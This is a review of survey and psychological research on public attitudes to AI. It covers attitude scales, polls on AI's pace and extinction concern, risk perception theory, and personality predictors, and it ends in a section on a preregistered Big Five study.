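# Personality, gender and expertise as predictors of attitudes to AI risk and AI acceleration

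## What the surveys measure and where public opinion stands

Research on attitudes to artificial intelligence (AI) examines who fears it, who welcomes it, who wants it developed faster or slower, and why people differ. Most of the evidence comes from pollsters and psychologists. Pollsters ask a sample of a country's adults a few questions. Psychologists give longer questionnaires to a few hundred people and test whether the answers correlate with personality, gender, age or knowledge of computers. Researchers offer competing explanations for the differences. Some argue that people react more to how a hazard feels than to how likely it is to hurt them. Others point to temperament, gender and unequal exposure to harm, technical expertise, or party loyalty.

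The answers matter because AI policy is still unsettled. Some politicians and technologists favour acceleration, which means developing AI as fast as possible with few restrictions. Others want safety rules, a slower pace or a halt. Each group needs to know where its supporters might come from.

### Five attitudes that are easy to confuse

The evidence on who likes and dislikes AI is inconclusive. In *Attitudes towards AI*, Stein, Messingschlager and colleagues (2024) attribute much of this to researchers using different and often improvised questions. Studies in this literature have measured at least five different attitudes.

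A general attitude to AI is how much a person likes or dislikes the technology overall. Psychologists usually measure it by averaging a person's agreement with about a dozen statements, while pollsters use a single question. Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026) tracks a typical one: does the increased use of AI in daily life make you more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally concerned and excited?

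AI anxiety is an emotion, which the polling firm Ipsos measures by asking people whether products and services that use AI make them nervous. It asks about excitement separately, and its *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) found that many people report both.

Perceived risk is how dangerous a person judges something to be, not the measured probability of harm. For example, respondents in YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) rated how serious the risks of AI are. A person can answer "very serious" without feeling anxious, and may be thinking of fraud or unemployment.

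Belief in existential risk is narrower, covering only the possibility that AI causes human extinction or an equally permanent catastrophe. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" This question measures how much people worry about existential risk, which might be quite different from how likely they think it is.

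Finally, pace preference is whether a person wants AI developed faster, slower or at its present speed. Pollsters mostly measure it indirectly, by asking whether AI is advancing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace.

People can use AI and still think it is advancing too quickly. In the February 2026 survey behind Pew Research Center's *The gender gap in AI* (2026), 49% of US adults said they used AI chatbots and 63% said AI was advancing too quickly. These figures add up to 112%, so at least 12% of adults must have said both. A study that measures only willingness to use AI will count those people as supporters, while one that measures only views on its pace will count them as critics.

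### The main questionnaires

Four questionnaires recur in the psychological studies. Each one scores people on how much they agree with a list of statements or how strongly they feel something.

The General Attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence Scale (GAAIS) has 20 statements, 12 about the benefits of AI and 8 about its drawbacks, and yields a score for each group. Researchers reverse the scoring of the negative statements, so a high score on them means that the person is more forgiving of AI's faults, not more critical. *The Roles of Personality Traits, AI Anxiety, and Demographic Factors* (2022), a study of 350 people that adapted the GAAIS into Turkish, uses this scoring.

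The same study used the AI Anxiety Scale, which has 21 items in four groups: anxiety about having to learn to use AI, about losing jobs to it, about humanlike AI ("configuration" anxiety), and anxiety that comes from not understanding how much AI depends on people ("sociotechnical blindness"). The scale doesn't measure how much people like AI, so an enthusiast and someone who never thinks about AI could both score at the bottom.

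The Attitudes Towards Artificial Intelligence scale (ATAI) is much shorter, with five items, and exists in German, Chinese and English. It takes a minute to fill in, but Stein and colleagues point out that having so few items made its scores notably unreliable.

Stein and colleagues built the fourth questionnaire, the ATTARI-12, to fix such faults. They wrote 24 statements and kept 12, half of them for AI and half against. The statements evenly cover what people think of AI, how they feel about it and what they intend to do with it, and the answers give one score from aversion to enthusiasm. Cronbach's alpha measures reliability and approaches 1 as answers to the items move more closely together. Researchers usually accept 0.7 or more, and the ATTARI-12 scored between 0.89 and 0.93 across the samples. When 150 German students filled in the questionnaire twice, about a month apart, their two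 scores correlated at 0.80. So general attitudes to AI are fairly stable, at least among students over a month, and it makes sense to look for stable causes.

It is more doubtful whether attitude to AI is a single thing. Stein and colleagues argue that acceptance and fear are two ends of one spectrum, and 79% of what the 12 items had in common reflected a single general attitude. The other 21% reflected only whether a statement was worded negatively. The Turkish study, *The Roles of Personality Traits, AI Anxiety, and Demographic Factors*, gives some reason to keep two scores, because knowledge of AI and computer use predicted warmer views of AI's benefits, while anxiety about humanlike AI predicted harsher views of its drawbacks. A person who is equally thrilled and frightened also gets the same middle score on the ATTARI-12 as one who does not care.

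The four questionnaires have more serious gaps on catastrophe and speed. None measures how fast people want AI to develop. Only the ATAI has an item on AI destroying humankind, and researchers average it with other items, so they seldom report it separately. Studies that use these questionnaires can show who likes AI or feels uneasy about it, but further evidence is needed to show who fears extinction or would vote for a slowdown.

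### Reading the numbers

Most of the personality research uses the Big Five, a standard model that describes personality by five traits. Openness covers curiosity, imagination and a taste for novelty, and conscientiousness covers diligence, care and self-discipline. Extraverts are outgoing and talkative. Agreeable people are warm, cooperative and trusting. Neuroticism is a tendency to anxiety and other negative emotions; some researchers reverse the scale and call it "emotional stability".

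The surveys vary a good deal in how well they measure personality traits. Stein and colleagues used 44 items and got alphas of 0.81 or better for all five traits. The Turkish researchers used a ten-item inventory with two items per trait, and in its original validation the alpha for agreeableness was only 0.40. Such noise tends to make real relationships look weaker, so finding no link between a trait and an attitude with a very short inventory is weak evidence that none exists.

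Most of the findings are reported using three statistics. One is the correlation (r), a number from -1 to 1 that describes how closely two measures move together, with 0 for no relationship. People who scored high on the ATTARI-12 also tended to like robots (r = 0.68) and voice assistants such as Alexa (r = 0.60), as one would hope for a measure of attitudes to AI. Scores were almost unrelated to people's tendency to give flattering answers about themselves (r = 0.04). Correlations between personality and attitudes are usually far smaller than 0.6, often between 0.1 and 0.3.

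A standardised coefficient (β) describes how many standard deviations an outcome shifts when one predictor rises by one standard deviation and the others stay constant. A standard deviation measures the typical spread of scores around the average. Among 298 Americans, Stein and colleagues found a β of -0.17 for age. The standard deviation of age was about 11 years and that of the attitude score was 0.81 points, so a person 11 years older than another, and otherwise alike, would score about 0.14 points lower on a scale from 1 to 5. This effect is tiny but statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce it.

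The plain correlation between age and attitude in that sample was -0.12, a little weaker than the β. Older participants were also more agreeable, and agreeable people liked AI more, which partly hid the negative association between age and attitude. A β can therefore change when researchers add or drop other predictors, so two studies with different predictors may report different coefficients for the same trait without contradicting each other.

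Variance explained (R²) is the share of the differences between people that a set of predictors accounts for. Age and gender together gave an R² of 0.02 in the same study. Adding eight personality traits and conspiracy mentality (a general readiness to believe that hidden groups control events) raised it to 0.14. The remaining 86% came from unmeasured factors and error. For a single predictor, R² is the square of the correlation (r), so a predictor with an r of 0.2 accounts for 4% of the differences.

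None of these figures can show what causes attitudes to AI. If anxious people dislike AI, for example, the anxiety may cause the dislike, or something else, such as alarming news about AI or losing a job, may cause both.

### Who answers the questions

In a probability sample, the pollster picks people at random from nearly the whole population, so that everyone has a known chance of selection. Some pollsters dial random telephone numbers, while others mail invitations to random addresses and build a standing panel from those who accept. Because the selection is random, the pollster can calculate a margin of sampling error.

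Anyone can sign up for an opt-in panel, usually in return for small payments. Opt-in pollsters try to correct the resulting bias with quotas and weights. For Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026), a market research company recruited 5,154 adults using quotas for gender, age, race, ethnicity and region. The researchers then weighted the answers to match the population on those characteristics and others, such as education and internet use. These adjustments correct only for the characteristics the researchers chose, not for careless or joking respondents, or for people who joined an online panel because they are unusually comfortable with technology. In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, Roser (2026) cites a notorious opt-in poll in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. When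 Pew put the same question to its random panel, the figure was 3%.

Psychologists mostly use convenience samples, made up of whoever is easy to reach. The participants in the Turkish study were 74% women and 24 years old on average. The 298 Americans who completed the ATTARI-12 personality study came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online tasks for pay, and about two-thirds of them were men. Their average attitude to AI was 3.60, on the positive side of the neutral 3, whereas Pew's random samples have found more Americans concerned than excited every year since 2021. The questions differ, but people who earn money through a website probably aren't typical in their feelings about technology. A skewed sample like this is a poor guide to how many people like AI, but it can still be a reasonable guide to whether agreeable people like AI more than disagreeable ones,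 if the same relationship holds among the people it missed.

Surveys of AI experts can't draw a random sample from a register of experts, because no such register exists. Surveyors instead start from an available list, such as authors or speakers at AI conferences, and depend on who replies. Surveys also define "expert" differently, and people with the strongest opinions may be the most likely to answer.

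### American opinion in late 2026

Most Americans think AI is moving too fast. In a poll of 2,140 adults that the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC ran in late September 2026, 64% said so and 8% said too slow (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) puts the share answering "about right" at 27%. The poll used a random sample and had a margin of error of 2.9 points. Other pollsters found similar results. In February, Pew Research Center included a "not sure" option and found 63% saying too quickly, 19% the right pace, 2% too slowly and 16% not sure. YouGov (2026), which uses an opt-in panel, found 71% for "too fast" and 2% for "too slowly" in early May.

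Between 2% and 8% of American adults, depending on the poll, think AI is developing too slowly. A national poll of 2,000 would therefore include only 40 to 160 people who might favour acceleration on principle. A policy of few restrictions could draw more supporters from the fifth to a quarter of adults who are content with the present speed.

Worry about extinction is also widespread, at least when pollsters ask about it. In September 2026, a Quinnipiac University poll found that 73% of adults were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival (38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned), while 14% were not so concerned and 11% were not concerned at all. The poll followed a run of public warnings about AI agents escaping control, which may have increased concern. In the same poll, 52% said they were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm, and 33% about AI agents acting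 on their own.

General attitudes lean the same way. Roser compared five American surveys from 2026, all with probability samples, and found more negative than positive answers in every one, though the size of the gap depended heavily on the wording. The table shows four of the questions, with results from Gallup (2026), Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), Pew and Quinnipiac. The figures for the last two pollsters in the table come from different months than the ones Roser used.

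| Pollster and date | Choice put to respondents | Negative | Positive | Middle answer | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, June | More concerned, more excited, or equally both | 52% | 9% | 37% | not shown |
| Gallup, May | More harm than good, more good than harm, or equal amounts | 39% | 9% | 52% | not shown |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–March | Negative, positive, equal, or not sure | 42% | 17% | 32% | 9% |
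| Quinnipiac University Poll, September | More harm or more good in day-to-day life | 53% | 34% | not offered | 13% |

When surveys offered a middle answer, between a third and a half of respondents chose it, and open enthusiasm fell to between 9% and 17%. A third of Americans said AI was good when there was no middle answer. Both results are accurate, and a campaigner could cite either. In the fifth survey, which Ipsos ran for ABC News and the Washington Post, strong opinions were mostly negative, with 17% calling AI "extremely bad" for society and 2% calling it "extremely good".

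Pew Research Center found that 38% of adults were more concerned than excited about AI in 2022 and 52% in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. The figure has stayed between 50% and 52% since then, even though AI systems have improved enormously. Gallup, by contrast, found that attitudes improved for two years and then cooled in 2026, most sharply among young adults.

### Other countries

Americans are unusually pessimistic about AI. Ipsos (2026) surveyed 32 countries and found that excitement and nervousness about AI were almost equally common overall, but differed widely between regions. On average, 64% of people in Asia and the Pacific said that AI products and services made them excited, and 52% said nervous. The figures were 56% and 47% in Latin America, 39% and 50% in Europe, and 29% and 65% in North America. The figures for Asia and the Pacific sum to 116%, so at least 16% of people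 there must have felt both.

In some cases, a country's language seems to predict attitudes to AI better than its location does. Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* (2026) groups the United States with Canada, Australia and Great Britain as the more nervous and less excited countries. Ipsos' *The British reserve* reports that 62% of Britons are nervous about AI, against a 32-country average of 50%.

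Gallup's international survey found more optimism. Chalfant (2026), in *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*, reports that positive feelings outnumbered negative ones in 34 of the 37 countries surveyed, though Diego-Rosell (2026), in *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use*, notes high levels of worry in the West. Most studies of personality, gender and party come from the United States or Europe, where the average person is wary, so the traits they link to disliking AI might not predict it in countries where most people are excited about AI.

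### How wording changes the answer

Support for stopping AI depends on the other options a survey offers. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a group that campaigns for restrictions on advanced AI, found just under two-thirds of American adults in favour of an immediate pause until developers prove that the technology is safe. A year later, Quinnipiac University Poll gave respondents four courses of action for AI companies. Only 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated, while 47% chose to slow down. Evidently, many people who accept a pause when it is the only proposal prefer something milder when they have the choice. Still, the combined 77% who wanted companies to slow or stop was well above the 64% who told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast.

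Survey results also depend on whether people can say they have no view. Eileen Yam, a researcher at Pew, told the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours that about 20% of the public will choose "not sure" on some AI questions if they can. Polls that leave the option out record those people as having an opinion.

Questions about priorities produce the highest numbers. About 8 in 10 adults told AP-NORC that keeping AI under human control should be an extremely or very important aim for the government, according to Fortune. Nearly as many said the same about protecting workers, and majorities also gave high importance to the environment and economic growth. Respondents rated each aim separately and could call all of them important, so the answers reveal little about what they would give up for any one of them. A question that states a trade-off is more informative. When Quinnipiac University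 Poll asked about making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", 86% were in favour and 9% against.

Quinnipiac's survival question measures concern, not how likely people think extinction is. Roser takes its 73% result to mean that most Americans believe there is a risk of AI threatening humanity's survival. That is fair if "a risk" means any chance above zero. But someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in a hundred could sensibly be very concerned, given the stakes, and someone who has never thought about the odds can be somewhat concerned because the question itself is alarming. A person could therefore answer "concerned" to Quinnipiac's question and "unlikely" to one about the likelihood of extinction without contradiction.

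Americans' forecasts about AI are milder than their concerns. When Pew Research Center asked in February 2026 what effect AI would have on society over the next 20 years, 40% expected a negative one, 31% an equal mix, 16% a positive one and 13% were not sure. Only 31% expected a negative effect on their own lives. The two polls were seven months apart and asked different questions, but it is unlikely that 73% of the country regarded extinction as probable when only 40% expected AI's effect on society to be negative. Many of the people who told Quinnipiac they were concerned were probably describing how they feel about the possibility.

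## Risk perception theory: worry follows how a hazard feels

Many Americans are more worried about AI than their own forecasts of its effects would suggest. Research on risk perception offers an explanation. People judge danger partly by how a hazard feels, and a hazard can feel dreadful without seeming likely to do harm. Most of the evidence comes from the psychometric approach, in which researchers ask people to rate many hazards on many qualities and look for patterns in the ratings.

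### From thirty hazards to two dimensions

In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr tried to estimate how much risk society accepts by comparing the risks and benefits of existing activities. According to *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception* by Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, he concluded that people tolerate about a thousand times more risk from voluntary activities, such as skiing, than from involuntary hazards, such as food preservatives, that bring the same benefit. His method assumed that society had already found roughly the right balance between the two. In *How safe is safe enough?* (1978), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein dropped that assumption and asked people directly how much risk they found acceptable.

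Their 76 participants came from the Oregon League of Women Voters, a civic group, and included members' husbands. They judged 30 activities and technologies, from bicycles to nuclear power. One group ranked them by the risk of dying, gave the least risky a score of 10 and scored the rest in proportion, so that 20 meant twice as risky. Another group did the same for benefits to society. Everyone then rated all 30 from 1 to 7 on nine qualities:

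- whether people run the risk voluntarily
- whether the harm is immediate or delayed
- how well the people exposed to the risk understand it
- how well science understands it
- whether skill or care can avert the harm
- whether the risk is new or old
- whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers
- whether people can think about it calmly or feel dread
- how likely a mishap is to be fatal

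The researchers averaged the answers to give each hazard a single score on each quality. They then ran a factor analysis, which finds ratings that rise and fall together and replaces them with fewer underlying dimensions. For example, if people tend to describe new hazards as poorly understood, the ratings of newness and understanding partly measure the same thing. Two dimensions captured 80% of the variation in the nine ratings.

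Later work, including Slovic's *Perception of risk* (1987), settled on the names dread risk and unknown risk for these factors. Dread risk combines a gut feeling of dread with lack of control, catastrophic potential, deadly consequences and an unfair split of risks and benefits. Unknown risk, or unfamiliarity, covers hazards that are new, hard to observe, slow to do harm and poorly understood. Dread risk predicts fear better than unknown risk does. According to Slovic and colleagues, the higher a hazard scored on dread, the riskier lay people thought it was and the more strictly they wanted it regulated.

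When researchers asked lay people to estimate annual deaths, their answers were fairly close to the technical estimates, so ignorance of the death toll doesn't explain why they judge risk differently from technical experts. When asked about "risk", lay people also gave weight to things like the potential for catastrophe and threats to future generations, while experts' judgements stayed close to the number of deaths.

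Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the study with 75 Americans recruited online in 2013. They ranked the 30 hazards by risk in much the same order as the original participants had (a rank correlation of 0.83), and the same two dimensions reappeared. The new participants rated nuclear power riskier than motor vehicles (64 versus 50), although cars kill and injure far more people. The dread ratings were further apart, at 5.3 out of 7 for nuclear power and 2.6 for motor vehicles.

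Together, the two dimensions accounted for 60% of the variation in perceived risk. But contrary to the popular version of the theory, participants gave higher risk scores to hazards they considered better known. Handguns and smoking, both very familiar, came near the top. Newness was associated with higher perceived risk when the other eight qualities were held constant, but with only 30 hazards and nine overlapping ratings, it is hard to separate the effect of one quality from the others.

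Unfamiliarity seems to matter more for how people react to accidents. Slovic and colleagues asked 78 students to rate, for each of 30 hazards, how far an accident that killed one or two people would serve as a warning of worse to come. These ratings correlated at 0.58 with dread, 0.71 with unfamiliarity and 0.92 with the best combination of the two. People learn little about buses when one skids on ice. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant killed nobody at the time, yet it led to stricter regulation and higher costs across the industry because people took it as a sign that nobody fully understood the technology.

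### Where AI would fall

AI seems to belong in the high-dread, high-unfamiliarity corner, alongside nuclear power in 1978. Rafe, Baitullah and Das (2026), in *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception and Their Differential Association with Community*, call it "prototypically high in novelty and low in perceived controllability". They did not ask anyone to rate AI on either quality, so this is an inference from what AI is like. The inference is reasonable because few people can opt out of an employer's or a government's use of AI, even its developers don't fully understand how it works, and some of them warn that it could kill everyone.

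The survey evidence is less direct. Widespread concern about human survival in Quinnipiac's poll suggests that many people see AI as potentially catastrophic, but Quinnipiac did not ask about dread or compare AI with other hazards. AI also may not stay unfamiliar for long, since about half of American adults already use chatbots. People could get used to it without becoming less afraid of it, and nuclear power offers a precedent. It was an outlier on both dread and unfamiliarity in 1978, but by 2013 it had fallen to tenth of the 30 hazards on unfamiliarity while remaining one of the most dreaded.

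Giving AI a single position may also be a mistake. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies and found that attitudes vary widely with how AI is used. People tend to support AI that assists human work, as in medical diagnosis, and to distrust AI that replaces human judgement or threatens civil liberties. The studies barely covered artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, even though it is the form most often linked to extinction.

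### The affect heuristic

The affect heuristic is one proposed explanation of how a feeling such as dread becomes a judgement. "Affect" here means the faint sense of good or bad that comes with thinking about something, and a heuristic is a mental shortcut. People judge a technology's risks and benefits from their overall feeling about it, rather than working out each separately. The more they like a technology, the more useful and the safer they judge it to be.

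The theory therefore predicts that perceived benefit will fall as perceived risk rises, and Ali Alhakami and Paul Slovic reported this pattern in 1994. The original psychometric study had found little relation between the two, and Fox-Glassman and Weber found none. But in both of these studies, one group scored the risks and another scored the benefits, so no individual's feelings could link the two sets of scores.

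The inverse link between perceived risk and perceived benefit could arise without feelings being responsible. Someone who thinks AI systems make a lot of mistakes could sensibly conclude that they are both less useful and more dangerous. Melissa Finucane and colleagues published two experiments in 2000 that give better evidence for the role of feelings. In one, students rated the risks and benefits of various activities and technologies, and some of the students had to do so under time pressure. The inverse link was stronger in that group, as one would expect if people rely on a quick feeling when they can't stop to think.

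In the other experiment, students read a short text that described either the benefits or the risks of nuclear power, natural gas or food preservatives as high or low. Information about one tended to shift judgements of the other. For instance, students who read that the benefits were high tended to lower their estimate of the risk, although the text gave no information about risk. Neither experiment dealt with AI, so they show that the mechanism exists but not how much of the worry about AI it produces.

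Some people don't follow the pattern. Slovic and colleagues describe a 1983 study that grouped people by how they judged a set of hazards. One group saw beneficial activities as safe and risky ones as useless, while another rated some activities as both risky and highly beneficial. The second attitude is common among people who build AI and also warn about it.

### How Germans judged 71 AI scenarios

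*Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) applied these ideas to AI in a survey of 1,100 German adults from an online panel, chosen to resemble the population in characteristics such as age, gender and education. Each participant rated a random 15 of 71 short statements about what AI might do or be within ten years. They used six-point scales for likelihood, personal risk, usefulness and overall value (how positive or negative the prospect seemed). The table shows average ratings for eight of the statements, rescaled to run from -100 to +100.

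| Within ten years, AI... | Likelihood | Risk | Usefulness | Overall value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| is misused by criminals | 68 | 68 | -27 | -66 |
| supervises our private life | 56 | 67 | -28 | -51 |
| escapes human control | 18 | 57 | -24 | -46 |
| destroys humanity | -20 | 42 | -29 | -43 |
| creates art that people trade for money | 15 | -11 | -38 | -16 |
| drives cars independently | 69 | 36 | 22 | 4 |
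| carries out medical diagnoses | 47 | 21 | 32 | 16 |
| improves our health | 20 | 5 | 31 | 24 |

People tended to rate riskier scenarios as less useful (r = -0.52). Valuable AI art was an exception, since people saw it as both safe and useless. Risk and usefulness together explained about 96% of the variation in overall value between scenarios, and usefulness was the stronger predictor (β of about 0.7, compared with -0.5 for risk). Likelihood did not correlate significantly with risk or value. This fits the idea that worry doesn't depend much on likelihood, although people may simply have rated how bad each scenario would be if it happened.

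The 96% mostly shows that people gave consistent answers, because calling something "useful" is close to calling it "positive". The choice of scenarios also matters, since a list that includes both "improves our health" and "decides about our death" will produce an inverse link between risk and usefulness almost by itself. Brauner and colleagues acknowledge that their selection could have biased the results, but point out that the same link appeared when they compared people. Those who saw more risk in AI across the 15 scenarios they rated also saw less benefit (r = -0.64).

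The ratings for human extinction fit the theory poorly. Few hazards could be more catastrophic, deadly or uncontrollable, yet participants rated "destroys humanity" about as risky as AI deciding who gets an important loan, and much less risky than AI making hiring and firing decisions. They may have rated it lower because they thought it unlikely, or because the question was about risk to them personally. Loss of control did seem to trouble people. When asked what AI governance should focus on, 45% chose human control and supervision, and no other answer got more than 13%.

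In the same study, older participants tended to see more risk (r = 0.20) and less benefit (r = -0.18). Participants with higher technology readiness, meaning willingness and ability to take up new technology, tended to see less risk (r = -0.15) and more benefit (r = 0.23). AI readiness, a measure of how well people feel they understand and can use AI, had slightly stronger correlations in the same directions. Women reported less of both kinds of readiness than men. They also gave AI a marginally lower overall value than men of the same age (β = -0.07), but this difference disappeared once the researchers controlled for both.

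These differences are small. Age, gender and the two kinds of readiness together accounted for 6% of the variation between people in perceived risk, 10% in perceived benefit and 7% in overall value. The correlations that Brauner and colleagues report imply that a person's average ratings of risk and benefit together account for much more of the variation in overall value, roughly 80%. Researchers can therefore predict fairly well whether someone likes AI from how risky and how useful that person thinks it is, but most of the variation in those perceptions remains unexplained.

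### Why one person worries more than another

The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg based his main objection to the psychometric approach on this gap. He argued that the approach explains why some hazards frighten people more than others on average, but is much worse at explaining why one person is more frightened than another. He also argued that averaging people's ratings makes the theory look more successful than it is.

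A small invented example shows how. Suppose four people rate three hazards from 1 to 9 for dread and for risk.

| | Bicycles | Chemical plant | Nuclear reactor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person A | dread 5, risk 5 | dread 7, risk 7 | dread 9, risk 9 |
| Person B | dread 5, risk 1 | dread 7, risk 3 | dread 9, risk 5 |
| Person C | dread 1, risk 5 | dread 3, risk 7 | dread 5, risk 9 |
| Person D | dread 1, risk 1 | dread 3, risk 3 | dread 5, risk 5 |
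| Average | dread 3, risk 3 | dread 5, risk 5 | dread 7, risk 7 |

In the bottom row, average dread predicts average risk ratings perfectly (R² = 1). Across the 12 individual pairs of ratings, the correlation is only 0.4 (R² = 0.16). For any single hazard, dread and risk ratings are uncorrelated across people. Persons A and B both dread the reactor intensely, but A rates its risk at 9 and B at 5. Averaging hides these differences because ratings above what dread would predict cancel out ratings below it. The theory correctly describes how all four people rank the hazards, but it can't be used to predict which of them would join a protest against the reactor.

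People also disagree a great deal about how to rank hazards. Fox-Glassman and Weber measured how similarly their participants ranked the 30 hazards, on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). Agreement was 0.37 for risk and 0.28 for dread. They warn that results based on averages probably exaggerate how consistent individuals are.

Slovic and colleagues had already tested the theory on individuals in the 1980s, using 95 lay people's ratings of the same 30 hazards. For each hazard, they checked whether the people who dreaded it more also thought it riskier. The correlation was at least 0.20 for only 13 of the 30 hazards. The perceived deadliness of a mishap correlated with perceived risk at 0.20 or more for 22 hazards, but the average correlation for catastrophic potential was only 0.11. Voluntariness, newness and most of the other qualities barely predicted perceived risk.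 The researchers called this "modest support" for applying the theory to individuals.

They also gave reasons to expect low correlations even if the theory were true. People make careless mistakes, and some avoid the ends of a scale while others use them freely. Averaging the ratings removes much of this noise. Correlations can also be low because people agree. If everyone dreads nuclear power about equally, dread can't explain why some people think it riskier than others do. A 1982 study of nuclear power by Gardner and colleagues avoided this problem by recruiting 367 people who were likely to disagree, including environmentalists, carwash attendants and nuclear engineers. It found many of the same relationships across people that earlier studies had found across hazards.

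This reply is only partly convincing. If half the variation in each rating is noise, an observed correlation of 0.20 would reflect a true one of 0.40. Dread would then account for 16% of the differences in perceived risk instead of 4%, which still leaves most of the disagreement unexplained. And a sample chosen for its strong disagreements will show larger correlations than the general public would. The psychometric approach is therefore less useful for predicting which people in a country will worry most about AI than for explaining why the country worries more about AI than about, say, power tools.

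### Are there distinct types of worrier?

Rafe and colleagues started with people rather than hazards, using a Pew survey of American adults from August 2024. In its random sample, 5,255 people answered all nine questions the researchers needed. Six measured concern about particular problems: biased decisions, impersonation, misuse of personal information, inaccurate information, loss of human connection and job losses. The other three covered general excitement or concern, trust in AI to make important decisions, and whether regulation goes far enough.

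The researchers applied latent class analysis, which assumes that the population contains a number of hidden groups, each with its own typical answers. A computer searches for the groups that best reproduce the answers people actually gave, and estimates how likely each person is to belong to each one. The researchers settled on four groups and named them:

- **Concerned Pragmatists (43%)** were mostly "very concerned" about each problem and wanted more regulation.
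- **Extreme Alarm (29%)** were "extremely concerned" about nearly everything.
- **Moderate Skeptics (18%)** were mostly "somewhat concerned".
- **AI Ambivalent (11%)** gave scattered answers, but were the most excited about AI and the most willing to trust it.

The groups that Rafe and colleagues found look a lot like points on a scale from calm to alarmed, because they differ mainly in whether their members tend to say "somewhat", "very" or "extremely". Rafe and colleagues argue that the groups are more than that and represent different kinds of people. The number of groups was partly a judgement call. The main measure of fit kept improving up to seven groups, the most they tried, but the gains were shrinking and a fifth group would have contained only 1.5% of the sample.

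People in the Extreme Alarm group also saw speeding, drunk driving and other local road hazards as more serious than the two least worried groups did. Some people may worry more about everything, which would help explain why the particular qualities of a hazard predict individual differences so poorly. Rafe and colleagues prefer an explanation based on cultural worldviews, but the survey did not measure those. Another possibility is that some people habitually choose the strongest answer available.

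Moderate Skeptics had the lowest opinion of AI's driving relative to human driving, even though they were less concerned about AI than the Extreme Alarm group. The researchers attribute this to distrust, but their own figures count against this explanation. About 46% of Moderate Skeptics distrusted AI to make important decisions, compared with 68% of Concerned Pragmatists and 79% of the Extreme Alarm group.

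The survey was run only once, more than two years ago, and none of its nine questions mentioned extinction or the pace of development. The Extreme Alarm group may therefore include many people who fear scams and job losses but have never thought about AI ending humanity. Demographics predicted group membership poorly. Men had about twice the odds of women of being AI Ambivalent rather than Concerned Pragmatists, but a model using gender, age, education, income, race, region and politics had a pseudo-R² (a rough equivalent of variance explained) of 0.025.

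## Temperament as an explanation: the Big Five, conspiracy mentality and dark traits

The people most alarmed by AI may simply be worriers, a possibility raised by the answers about road hazards in Rafe and colleagues' survey. Psychologists who study temperament argue more broadly that stable personality traits shape how people react to new technologies, including AI.

Temperament could plausibly help explain attitudes to AI. Personality changes slowly, and most adults had roughly their present personality before they had any opinion about AI, so those opinions are unlikely to have shaped their personality. There are also plausible ways for traits to influence attitudes. Agreeable people tend to trust others, and trust matters when people can't check for themselves what a system does or what the company behind it intends. Neurotic people are quicker to see threats, and AI presents many. Open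 people are curious and enjoy novelty, which may make them more receptive to AI.

Researchers can easily invent a mechanism for almost any result. Extraverts might welcome AI because they are less apprehensive, or resent it because it replaces human company. The most useful studies are therefore those in which researchers committed to predictions before they saw the data.

### A preregistered test

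Stein and colleagues registered 11 hypotheses and a plan for testing them before collecting data for their study of American online workers. Nine hypotheses were about personality and the other two were about age and gender. The researchers recruited 353 people and kept 298, after removing those who gave inconsistent ages, could not name the vegetable in a photograph, misidentified the topic of the study or rushed. They departed from the plan once, lowering the minimum completion time from four minutes to three because the original limit would have excluded 81 people. Applying the original limit gave much the same results.

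Besides the Big Five, they measured the Dark Triad of antisocial traits: Machiavellianism (calculated manipulation of others), psychopathy (impulsive antisocial behaviour, with little fear) and narcissism (grandiosity and a sense of entitlement). They measured conspiracy mentality with five statements, some about important events that the public never hears of and others about secret activities behind events that seem unconnected. The outcome was general attitude to AI, measured with the ATTARI-12, their own 12-item scale. Each coefficient in the table is adjusted for age, gender and all the other traits.

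| Trait | Why it might matter | Predicted link with liking AI | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | excitement about new possibilities | positive | 0.11 |
| Conscientiousness | unease about systems that are hard to understand or predict | negative | -0.01 |
| Extraversion | less apprehension | positive | 0.07 |
| Agreeableness | a warm and cooperative outlook | positive | 0.27 |
| Neuroticism | anxiety and vulnerability to stress | negative | 0.10 |
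| Machiavellianism | fear that AI surveillance will expose schemes | negative | 0.09 |
| Psychopathy | little fear of anything | positive | -0.05 |
| Narcissism | attraction to AI that could preserve or enhance the self | positive | -0.05 |
| Conspiracy mentality | suspicion of the powerful groups that control AI | negative | -0.22 |

Of the nine traits, only agreeableness and conspiracy mentality had statistically significant coefficients. Both had p-values below 0.001, small enough to remain significant after a strict correction for testing 11 hypotheses. Older people also liked AI a little less, while gender made no detectable difference. Openness narrowly missed significance (p = 0.065), but its simple correlation with attitude was significant (r = 0.14), so it may still predict attitude.

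Together, all the predictors explained 14% of the differences in attitude. The Big Five contributed 8 percentage points of this and conspiracy mentality 4, while the Dark Triad added almost nothing.

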